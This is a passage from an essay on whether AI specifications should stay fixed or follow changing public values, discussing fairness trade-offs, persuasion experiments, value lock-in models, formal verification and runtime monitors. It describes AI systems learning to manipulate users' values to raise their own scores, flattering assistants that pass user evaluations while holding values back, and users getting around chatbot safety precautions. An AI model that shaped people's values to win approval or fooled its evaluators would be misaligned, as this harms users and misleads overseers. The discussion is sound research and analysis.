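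They also recommend designs that remain good enough under several sets of values. Suppose one program finds 95 of every 100 tumours in men and 85 in women, while another finds 89 in both. If men and women have equal numbers of tumours, the uneven program finds 90 overall and the even one 89, so people who care about the total will prefer the uneven program. People who judge a program by the group it serves worst will prefer the even one, which scores 89 to the other's 85. Averaged over both ways of judging, the uneven program scores 87.5 and the even one 89, so a designer who does not know which view will prevail has reason to choose the even one. But a specification that required 90 overall would reject it, and the method protects only against changes in values that somebody has anticipated.

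Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion leaves open how often to revise the standard. A fixed specification will eventually misjudge some systems, but revising it has drawbacks, including the loss of a stable rule that people can hold developers to.

### How far its supporters go

In TNW's *Our goal shouldn’t be to build merely ‘trustworthy’ AI* (2020), Mariarosaria Taddeo, then deputy director of the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that ethics "should be seen more as a practice than as a thing". Taddeo argued that guidelines on AI need constant reassessment because changes in technology and society raise new ethical questions. But Taddeo also rejected the term "trustworthy AI". In Taddeo's view, trusting a system means delegating a task to it and no longer supervising it, which would be dangerous with systems that attackers can manipulate. Taddeo called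 instead for reliable AI and continuous monitoring to check that systems still behave as expected. Such monitoring re-tests the systems, unlike reassessment, which may lead to changes in the guidelines themselves.

In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) want AI systems themselves to reason about values over the long term and adapt as those values change. As people become more aware of environmental problems, for example, a system might have to give sustainability more weight. It would also have to recognise temporary changes. If a manager tells an honest employee to withhold information from a client during negotiations, the employee's virtual assistant should not conclude that the employee no longer values honesty.

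Their paper is about designing systems rather than certifying them, and they do not settle what correct alignment would look like. An assessor would still need an up-to-date specification to decide whether a system had adapted well or drifted. If the system supplied that specification, it could improve its score by changing the test, which is the danger Pu and colleagues describe.

Doteveryone, a think tank on responsible technology, was more sceptical. It considered creating a trustmark for digital products, similar to the Fairtrade label on food, and decided against it. In *We're Not Yet Ready for a Trustmark for Technology*, Kitcher and James, who both worked there, explain that digital products change through updates and new data, and people's attitudes towards them also change, which makes useful common standards hard to set and apply. Re-testing could deal with changes to the products,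 so only the changing attitudes are a reason to revise the standard itself. Kitcher and James do not call for such revisions, however. They concluded that a trustmark was not the most useful thing their organisation could do, although the "not yet" in their title leaves room for one later.

### A system that stays the same

The program that finds 95 of every 100 tumours in men and 85 of every 100 in women is a test case for the argument. The hospital knew of this difference from the start. Doctors and patients now reject it, although neither the program nor its setting has changed. The question is whether the program has become untrustworthy or was never trustworthy.

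A thing can gain or lose a property without changing in itself, as a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child. If trustworthiness depends on what people may reasonably expect at a given time, the program was trustworthy when the hospital bought it and no longer is. Moral realists, who hold that values do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, would more naturally say that women were always entitled to equal detection, so the program never deserved their trust and people have only now noticed.

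Van de Poel points out that realists find it hard to explain how values themselves could change, while people who base values on desires can explain that easily but struggle to say why a change might be a mistake. Van de Poel's account of values as beliefs allows an answer in between. On this account, a device that designers built on the best knowledge of their day may become unacceptable once people have more evidence or experience. The hospital's patients may have had good reasons to trust the program and still have been wrong, like patients who took a drug before anyone knew it was harmful. Whether their trust was "warranted" depends on whether the word refers to their reasons or to the facts about the program.

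The reverse case shows why people's actual expectations cannot determine whether a system is trustworthy. Suppose women became so used to worse results that they stopped expecting better ones. If a system only had to meet people's actual expectations to be trustworthy, the program would become trustworthy again, and a hospital could make its systems more trustworthy by lowering its patients' expectations.

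Expectations may also rise because something better becomes available. If a rival program finds 92 of every 100 tumours in both groups, patients can reasonably ask for it, even if their values haven't changed and the old program was once the best anyone could buy.

Whether the program became untrustworthy or always was, the specification for the hospital's next purchase needs a limit on the gap between men and women. But if the program was never trustworthy, the hospital has a stronger reason to re-examine old scans from women and to ask what it owes those whose tumours the program missed.

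### Changed opinions and good reasons

Critics can object that a change of opinion is not in itself a reason to change a standard, because opinions may shift through propaganda, fear or fashion. Dewey, whose philosophy van de Poel and Kudina build on, wrote that the fact that people desire something "only raises the question of its desirability". The White House, for example, instructed NIST to remove references to diversity and climate change. Some people will regard that revision as progress and others as regress, and the change in officials' priorities does not show who is right.

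*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a paper from a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, accepts that values change but distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. It argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or hold back legitimate ones. The distinction matters more if AI influences its users' values, as it does in a mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026).

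Supporters of revision can reply that people often have a reason for changing their opinion. People who turn against a technology after living with it for years may have learned something that its designers could not have known. A standards body should then try to find out what they have learned before it changes the standard.

Some requirements are justified partly by what people expect. How close a robot may come to a pedestrian without being rude depends largely on local custom, and if the custom changes, so does the right distance. Fairness to a minority does not depend on most people's expectations in this way. If most people stopped caring whether a lending program misjudged applicants from one neighbourhood, those applicants would still have just as strong a complaint. The objection to changing the standard is therefore strongest where a requirement protects people from the majority,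 and weakest where it reflects a convention.

### Slow change and occasional revision

If values take decades to change, revising a specification every ten years or so might be enough. The library survey supports this objection, since opinion on communist books would hardly have changed between reviews.

Supporters can answer that averages hide sudden changes. Concern about AI in the Pew surveys rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, so a standard reviewed in 2022 could have been badly out of date a year later. But sudden changes may also be short-lived. A body that relaxed its privacy requirements at the start of the pandemic might soon have had to restore them.

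Even slow changes in values can add up over the life of an AI system, which may be longer than anyone planned. McKinlay and colleagues point to the many outdated computer systems that organisations still depend on, and advise making AI systems easy to change or replace. Because the AI Act exempts unchanged systems that are already on the market, an employer could still be using a 2027 recruitment program in the 2040s.

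Some AI systems may reflect outdated values from the start. Daryani and colleagues asked four language models to estimate how each country's population would answer questions from the World Values Survey. When the prompt named no year, the models' estimates for a country best matched a survey that was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. The measure is coarse, because the surveys are years apart and the lag is at most about one round. Still, a developer who relied on such a model to judge what people find acceptable would probably start with values that were several years old.

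Reviewing the specification every few years, with an extra review after a sharp and lasting change in values, would deal with most of the changes the surveys show, so none of this justifies continual revision. Old systems need a deadline for meeting the revised requirements, since more frequent revision would not help with systems that remained exempt.

### Societies that disagree

A standard may be unable to follow society's values because a divided society has no single set of them. Tzeng and Dignum, who favour adaptation, acknowledge this problem, pointing out that even people in a single community may disagree about whether a sarcastic post is funny or offensive. Van de Poel and Kudina add that a new interpretation of a value may exist alongside the old one instead of replacing it.

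Two views of fairness can conflict in lending. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in one group and 40 in the other would repay. A perfectly accurate program approves exactly those 100 people. This satisfies someone who thinks fairness means treating equally reliable borrowers alike, but not someone who thinks it means equal approval rates, because the rates are 60% and 40%. No program can satisfy both views here. To approve 50 people in each group, for example, the lender would have to refuse 10 who would repay and accept 10 who would not.

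Supporters of revision can reply that a fixed specification has the same problem. Whoever wrote it had to choose one view of fairness, and keeping the text unchanged doesn't help the people who disagreed. People who disagree about values may still agree about a requirement. A lender who cares about profit and a campaigner who cares about equality both have reason to object to a program that turns away reliable borrowers. Where a choice affects only the user, the developer can offer settings, as van der Weij and colleagues suggest for apps, but a bank cannot let each applicant choose the rule for approving loans.

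A divided public creates a difficulty that a fixed specification avoids. Suppose support for equal approval rates moves between 48% and 52% from one survey to the next. A standards body that followed the majority would reverse the requirement each time, although few people had changed their minds. Some reversals might not reflect any change in opinion, since even a random sample of 3,488 people, the size of Pew's latest survey, has a margin of error of about 1.7 points in either direction. The body would need a rule for how large and how lasting a shift must be to justify changing the requirement, and it could not get that rule from a survey.

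## When AI systems shape the values by which they are judged

A standards body that finds a large and lasting shift in public opinion still has to ask what caused it. Suppose the specification for companion chatbots forbids them to say "I love you" to users, and 70% of adults support the rule. Over the next five years, millions of people talk to chatbots that argue, whenever the subject comes up, that such declarations are harmless. Support falls to 40%, and the body drops the rule. The survey figures would be the same whether people had learned from experience that the declarations do no harm or had been persuaded by the chatbots. In the second case, the companies would have helped set the standard for their own products.

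An AI system's actions may change the preferences and values against which people later evaluate it, which Großmann (2026) calls "performative target shift" in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. In Großmann's example, frequent contact with AI could gradually make people more willing to let it act on its own. Values also change for reasons unrelated to AI, but a standard that follows those changes is not shaped by the product it is supposed to judge.

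A developer can cause such a shift without intending to. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, to whom a system can choose whether to show conspiracy theories. Bob hates them and scores his first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. His total score returns to zero after the second exposure and is positive from the third. If the developer trains the system to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, it therefore learns to convert him, although he did not want this beforehand. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained over long periods to maximise clicks have roughly this objective.

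### How far AI can move opinions

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to favour one side, and it shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people in all, on issues such as the death penalty. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help found it reasonable and balanced. Scientific American reports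 that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

Conversations with AI systems can have larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. Most talked to a model that had been instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people about 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a control group. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Giving a model information about the person added less than one point. Telling it to offer facts and evidence worked better, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

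Someone can change their mind about a policy because of a new factual claim, true or false, without changing their values. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring values themselves. The researchers built one chatbot that argued from deontology, the view that some moral rules hold whatever the consequences, and another that argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more alone.

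Each chatbot strengthened the moral leaning it argued for and left the other leaning unchanged. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by about 1.0 in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still about 0.5 and 0.7. Because the dilemmas were the same each time, some participants may have remembered particular arguments without changing their general principles. But in a second experiment the shifts also affected people's views on social and political policies, which memory alone would not easily explain.

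A smaller experiment points the same way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower the high ratings and raise the low ones. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average high rating fell from 7.5 to 6.8. Only 26 of them had given low ratings, and the average of these rose from 3.2 to 4.7. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the comparison scenarios could not show how large this effect would be because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the sample is small and the chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the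 acts.

AI can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge some of them to sign real petitions. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points higher in the other. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. A standards body that treats petitions or consultation responses as a sign of changing values could therefore mistake more activity by existing supporters for a change in people's views.

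In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the AI a side and recruited participants. The results show what AI can do when someone directs it and people pay attention, which may be more than an ordinary assistant does by accident. The researchers also did not try to find out whether people who use AI come to expect less of it, which is the change that matters most for a standard.

### How influence could become lock-in

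Lock-in occurs when AI systems built on one period's values keep reinforcing those values, so that they stop changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) explains how double counting could cause this. Users tell a chatbot what they believe, and the developer trains the next version on what they say. The new version repeats those beliefs to the users, who take this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects their own opinions. They become more confident, and the next round of training passes that confidence on to the model.

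In their mathematical version, one chatbot and many users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone combines their own evidence with what they hear, giving another's opinion a weight of 1 if they trust it as much as their own. Whether the loop amplifies itself depends on

number of users × the chatbot's weight on each user × each user's weight on the chatbot.

If this product is above 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer, even though every user keeps collecting good evidence. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The result depends on nobody noticing the loop, because a developer who knew that users were repeating the chatbot's opinions could discount those opinions. It also assumes that the question has a true answer. Some disputes about values may not have one, but double counting could make people overconfident about those too.

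Evidence from real people is less complete. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed, and their judgments became more biased. This result shows only the AI's influence on people, which is half of the feedback loop, and the task had little to do with moral values.

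Qiu and colleagues looked for the full feedback loop between users and models in about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT over a year. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model changes. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. They call the evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred.

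### A model of assistants that hold their users back

The loop can also slow a change in values without producing false certainty. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Their model has three main quantities:

- *V*, the user's values
- *M*, the assistant's model of those values
- *E*, the values that suit current conditions

Each can have many dimensions, but one is enough to show how the model works, such as how much weight to give privacy against convenience. At each step, the assistant updates its model by moving it part of the way towards the user's present values:

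*M*(t+1) = *M*(t) + *l*[*V*(t) − *M*(t)],

where *l* is the assistant's learning rate. The user's values move according to

*V*(t+1) = *V*(t) + *a*[*M*(t) − *V*(t)] + *w*[*E*(t) − *V*(t)] + social influence + random exploration.

Here *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull and *w* is the rate at which the user learns from experience. The assistant pulls the user's values back toward earlier ones because *M* is an average of the user's past values.

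Now leave out social influence and random exploration, and let *E* move at a constant speed *v*. Eventually *V* and *M* move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. For *M* to advance by *v* at every step, *l*(*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so the assistant's model trails the user by *v*/*l*. For *V* to advance by *v*, the user's learning has to supply that movement and also overcome the assistant's pull:

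*w*(*E* − *V*) = *v* + *a*(*V* − *M*) = *v* + *av*/*l*.

Dividing by *w* gives the distance by which the user trails suitable values:

*E* − *V* = *v*(1 + *a*/*l*)/*w*.

Tomašev and colleagues obtain the same distance in continuous time, as *v*(*a* + *l*)/(*lw*). The table uses *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1. Its last column shows how many steps the user takes to close 90% of the gap when *E* instead jumps once and then stays constant.

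| Assistant | User behind suitable values | Assistant's model behind user | Steps to close 90% of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*a* = 0) | 0.1 | – | 22 |
| Slow to learn (*a* = 0.2, *l* = 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 133 |
| Quick to learn (*a* = 0.2, *l* = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 32 |

The two assistants influence the user equally strongly, but the slow one moves the user towards values they held much longer ago. The outcome depends on the ratio of *a* to *l*, so a developer could remove most of the delay by making the assistant learn faster. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updates might make the system unstable in practice.

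Their simulations used 1,000 users, each with an assistant, and values with 60 dimensions. As *a* rose, users fell further behind and did worse by the model's measure of well-being. After a sudden change in *E*, recovery took much longer when *a* was above about 0.25 and *l* was below about 0.1. In one run with an extreme change, users with *a* = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with *a* = 0.5 stayed far behind and kept using their assistants.

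Tomašev and colleagues call that situation a "trust trap". In the model, people decide how much to rely on an assistant by how well it matches their own values, without checking whether both have fallen behind. At the default setting, the probability of use is exp(−5*d*²), where *d* is the distance between *V* and *M*. For the slow assistant in the table, *d* is 0.2 and the probability is 82%. If its pull doubled to 0.4, the user would trail suitable values by 0.9 instead of 0.5, but would rely on the assistant as much as before because *d* would still be 0.2. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape, since an assistant that always seems to agree hides even its mismatch with the user.

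If evaluators ask users whether an assistant reflects their values, an assistant that was holding those values back would still score well. Frequent re-testing would not help, because the test measures the distance between *V* and *M*, and the problem is the distance from both to *E*.

### What the model takes for granted

To measure that larger distance, an assessor would need to know *E*, and the model does not explain how. Tomašev and colleagues assume that suitable values exist and that people lose by falling behind them. These assumptions already imply part of the conclusion, that an assistant which pulls people towards their past values does harm whenever *E* keeps moving. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some social change is harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to older values could then protect people. In that case, the same 0.5 would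 measure how far the assistant had kept its user from following a bad trend.

Adaptive alignment, the remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose, has the same difficulty. The assistant's pull weakens when the user is far from *E* and recovers when the user has caught up. But a developer who could measure that distance would already know which values people ought to hold. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need a substitute measure. This might be popularity or engagement, and either could reward the assistant for following a fashion.

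The model also leaves out ways an assistant might speed up change. If the slow assistant explained new circumstances well enough to raise its user's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5, the user would trail by 0.1, the same as with no assistant. The model also assumes that the pull *a* stays the same however rarely the user turns to the assistant, so a dissatisfied user cannot escape it by giving the assistant up. Nobody has measured *a*, *l* or *w* in real people. The persuasion experiments do not provide direct estimates, because the AI in those experiments pulled people towards a position that researchers had chosen, whereas the assistant in this model pulls people towards their own past values.

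The comparison between the two assistants still holds despite these objections. Whether or not *E* deserves to be followed, a system that is slow to notice a change in its user and strongly influences that user will delay the change. In most versions of the model, the change is only delayed. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the user always catches up eventually after a single change in conditions, so their "lock-in" is milder than the permanent error in Qiu and colleagues' model.

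### Why influence counts against both positions

Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A developer who holds the assistant to her original request protects her from a moment of weakness but also blocks a sincere change of mind. If the developer instead trains it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat vegetables.

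A fixed standard resembles Alice's original request. If developers build a system around one period's values and it discusses moral questions with millions of people, it may help to keep those values in place. Tomašev and colleagues consider this in an extension where the developer also pulls every assistant towards a fixed set of values. Suppose two communities have suitable values of +1 and −1, the developer's values are 0, and the developer's pull on the slow assistant equals its learning rate of 0.05. With *w* = 0.1, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Here the effect is permanent, because the assistants keep pulling towards 0. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, chatbots moved people towards principles that the researchers had written in, which suggests that such a pull is possible.

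Lock-in is a risk mainly where a specification determines what a system tells people about right and wrong, or which choices it encourages. A limit on how many tumours a program may miss does little to change anyone's moral views. Even a specification for how a chatbot discusses morality could require it to present several views fairly, and could stay fixed while users changed their minds.

A standard that responds to people's values has the opposite weakness, because those values can be manipulated. If chatbots persuade the public to accept a practice, a standards body that follows public opinion will approve it, and companies that profit from the practice have a reason to do the persuading. Revising the standard regularly doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a user has become a conspiracy theorist, a developer who asks him again what he wants will hear that he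 wants more conspiracy theories. A standards body that surveys the public every five years would have the same problem if respondents had spent those years using the products.

Responsive institutions can also reinforce a delay. In another extension of the DeepMind model, *E* moves partly on its own and partly towards the average of people's values, at a rate *k* that represents how quickly institutions respond. Its steady speed becomes

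*v* / [1 + *k*(1 + *a*/*l*)/*w*].

With *k* = 0.05 and *w* = 0.1, conditions change at 67% of their original speed if nobody has an assistant, at 59% with the quick assistant and at 29% with the slow one. The assistants slow the public down, and institutions that follow the public move no faster than it does. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Whether the slowdown is a loss depends on whether the change was worth having.

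### Telling legitimate influence from illegitimate

Banning all influence would be too strict, because people use some systems to change themselves. A student wants a tutor to change what they find interesting, and a patient may want a therapy chatbot to weaken habits of thought that they currently endorse. Supporters of a responsive standard therefore need a way to decide which of the changes caused by AI to accept and which to discount.

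One approach is to estimate how people's values would have developed without the system. A standards body could do this by randomly giving some people access to a chatbot and comparing their views with everyone else's a year later. This would measure the chatbot's influence but not whether that influence was good. The comparison also becomes harder as AI spreads, since people who avoid chatbots still talk to people who use them. Carroll and colleagues also observe that treating the values people would have had without AI as correct gives up any improvement that AI could bring.

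Asking people afterwards whether they are glad to have changed is also unreliable when the influence has altered the values they use to answer. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter condition, "unambiguous desirability", under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person, before or after any change it could cause, would rate the outcome at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. A tutor might meet this condition if the student wanted to learn mathematics beforehand and was later glad to have learned it. In Bob's case, the system can meet it only by leaving him alone. The condition prevents a system from justifying its influence with approval that the influence itself produced, but it also rules out changes that people resist at first and have good reason to welcome later.

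Assessors can also test how an AI system persuades people, by checking for false claims and hidden intentions. Both are common grounds for calling influence manipulative, and checking for them does not require deciding which values are right. The political experiments suggest that checking facts would catch some manipulation, since the most persuasive methods made the models less accurate. Disclosure looks less promising, because warnings did not protect people from the biased writing assistant. A chatbot could pass both checks and still mislead, for example by offering only the true facts that favour one side.

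Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can separate good influence from bad, because the same mathematics can describe both. If the system had shown Bob difficult music instead of conspiracy theories, and he had hated it at first but come to love it, his scores could be identical, but many people would then approve of the system's persistence. The two cases differ in what Bob comes to value and why, so somebody has to make a moral judgment about that difference.

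One proposal is to let a fair process, rather than a fixed list of values, determine what AI is aligned with. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but it moves the problem to defining what makes a process fair. Performative target shift makes that harder, since the people who take part may have formed their views in conversation with the systems they are judging. Großmann favours judging whether a particular system has failed against targets fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what people could have known at the time. The companion chatbots would then be judged by the rule in force when the companies released them, even if the chatbots had since persuaded most of the public to oppose it.

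## The argument for keeping the specification fixed

A fixed specification guards against AI systems that change the public's mind, but it would have advantages even if AI never influenced anyone's values. Its defenders can appeal to accountability, verification, comparison, planning and the protection of rights.

Suppose a public agency uses software to screen claims for housing benefit. When the software flags a claim as suspicious, the agency suspends payment until an officer has investigated. The specification allows the software to flag at most 2 of every 100 honest claimants among recent immigrants, and at most 2 of every 100 among everyone else. Of 100,000 honest claimants, 10,000 are recent immigrants, so up to 200 of these immigrants may have their payments wrongly suspended.

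Then, after a series of newspaper stories about fraud, public opinion alone changes, and 65% of voters say they would accept a limit of 6 in 100 for immigrants. With this limit, the software could catch 200 more fraudulent claims, but up to 600 honest immigrants would lose their payments.

### Accountability

It seems unfair to punish people for breaking a rule they could not have known about. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight conditions for governing people through rules, and they forbid this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), he held that rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and that officials should apply them as announced. Fuller wrote that judging people by retrospective rules shows indifference to their "powers of self-determination". INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*, a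 course text for Indian universities, sums up the need for stability in the line "A law that changes every day is worse than no law".

Großmann gives another reason to fix the target of AI alignment in advance. Without a fixed target, people can describe almost any harmful result as "unintended" afterwards, and calling a system misaligned means little more than that things turned out badly. Großmann imagines that an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. This might have been acceptable by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later did severe harm, anyone who judged by consequences alone would have to call the system that invented them misaligned.

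As an argument for a fixed specification, this becomes:

1. A developer deserves blame for a system's failure only if the developer could have known beforehand what would count as failure.
2. The developer can know this only if the specification stays fixed.
3. Therefore, people who want to hold developers to account must keep the specification fixed.

The problem with step 2 is that a developer needs notice of the rule, but a rule can change often without anyone losing notice of it. An agency could revise its specification every year, date each version, and judge each decision by the version in force at the time. Fuller treated notice and constancy as separate conditions, and in *The Morality of Law* he gave about twelve pages to retroactive laws and only two to the constancy of law through time.

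Constancy still matters, because people cannot follow rules that change faster than they can learn them. But Marmor (2003), in *The Rule of Law and its Limits*, calls constancy only a rough standard. Law can change too slowly as well as too often, and Marmor thinks it makes little sense to call a change very slightly too fast. Such a rough standard rules out rewriting a specification every week, but it cannot determine whether to revise it every three years or every six.

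Suppose the agency's contractor broke last year's limit by wrongly flagging 5% of honest immigrants, or 500 people, and the agency raises the limit to 6% this year. The people affected can still hold the contractor to last year's limit. From now on, a 5% error rate is allowed. The accountability argument gives no reason to object to that, since the contractor knows the new limit as well as the old one.

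### Verification

A second argument starts from what assessors do:

1. An assessor can prove or test only a definite statement about a system.
2. If the statement changes, the old result may not show whether the system satisfies the new one.
3. People should not rely on a dangerous system without such evidence.
4. Therefore, the specification should stay fixed.

This conclusion is too strong, because a statement can be definite without being permanent. The assessor needs it to stay the same from the start of the test until the certificate expires. After that, the agency can write a new statement and the assessor can test again.

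The benefit case also shows that not every new statement requires new evidence. Software verified at a limit of 2% also satisfies a limit of 6%, but a tighter limit requires more testing. In the test that allows no failures, a 2% limit takes 149 randomly chosen honest claims from immigrants, and a 1% limit takes 299. The need for verification therefore means that the agency must do more testing to give immigrants more protection, but can reduce their protection without any new tests.

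Even the researchers who demand the most from a specification do not ask for a permanent one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that ordinary testing is too weak for powerful AI systems. Months of evaluation, they point out, did not stop users from getting around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative has three components:

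- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable
- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a verifier, which proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not

The system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has nothing to gain by pushing some score ever higher. The specification must also be very accurate, because a measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Ideally, the limits on risk should come from collective deliberation.

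Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7. At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties, such as a robot avoiding collisions. Engineers already do this routinely. A level 7 specification would completely encode everything humans might want, in all contexts. Even a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is very hard to formalise, because whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

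Critics doubt that such proofs would show much about the real world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that they can apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of it. Dickson notes that the engineers who verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander did not prove that the lander would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not make the software fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

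*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, answers both criticisms. A world model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Monitors can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. The reply concedes that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

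The world model may be wrong, which is a reason to limit how long a guarantee lasts. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a system that is safe according to the model has at least about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of being safe in reality over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each new round of verification is also a chance to revise the specification, and the reply to critics recommends version control so that people can improve specifications over time.

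Cost is a better argument for keeping specifications longer. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once researchers have a satisfactory specification and efficient methods of proof, they can check each new system against it much more cheaply. Frequent revision would lose part of that saving. But this is only a reason to revise less often, and an agency could still change the specification if it had a good enough reason.

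### What computer-checked proofs have covered

Some researchers argue that such proofs are impossible in general. Großmann cites results showing that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will cause harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, answers an argument of this kind with a program whose behaviour anyone can predict: it prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Großmann accepts that the general results leave room for proofs about restricted systems, which are the kind researchers have produced.

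For neural networks, a typical task is to prove that no input within a certain range can produce an output outside another range. Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the next round, which again compared the tools' speed and the size of the problems they could handle. Both rounds used a standard format for specifications, because a tool cannot start until someone has stated the property to prove.

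AI systems have also become good at proving properties of ordinary software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a method that turns programming-contest problems into programs, translates those programs into the proof language Lean and generates a formal statement of what each program should do. Once this statement is fixed, AI agents look for a proof or a refutation, and a small trusted program checks every step. These results apply to conventional code, so a correct proof about a payment program establishes nothing about the language model that decides when to run it.

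For agents built on language models, the results are more modest. *Lean4Agent* (2026) presents a way to check an agent's planned workflow before deployment, under stated assumptions about its steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that only runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, was demonstrably used in production. Such monitors give guarantees for one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the agent complete its task safely.

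Writing the specification has proved particularly difficult. According to the survey, when language models translate ordinary language into formal rules, the rules are usually well formed but often mean something different from the original. A proof based on a bad translation gives false assurance. *LiveFMBench* (2026) reported in May that AI tools still failed to produce correct formal specifications even under favourable conditions. Newer models may do better, but the difficulty is partly one of principle. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that the usual methods show that a program meets its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people intended.

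The benefit agency could use proofs for part of its specification. It might prove that the software never suspends a payment without recording a reason, or that changing only a claimant's recorded nationality never changes the result. Neither proof would show that the software meets the 2% limit. Software that ignores nationality can still flag immigrants more often because of their addresses or short work histories, and no proof about the software can show whether a claimant is honest. To check the limit, the agency needs a random sample of claims that officers have fully investigated.

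### Comparison

People also want to know whether systems are getting better and which one is best. This gives a third argument:

1. Two results show which system is better only if they measure the systems against the same requirement.
2. A revised specification contains a different requirement.
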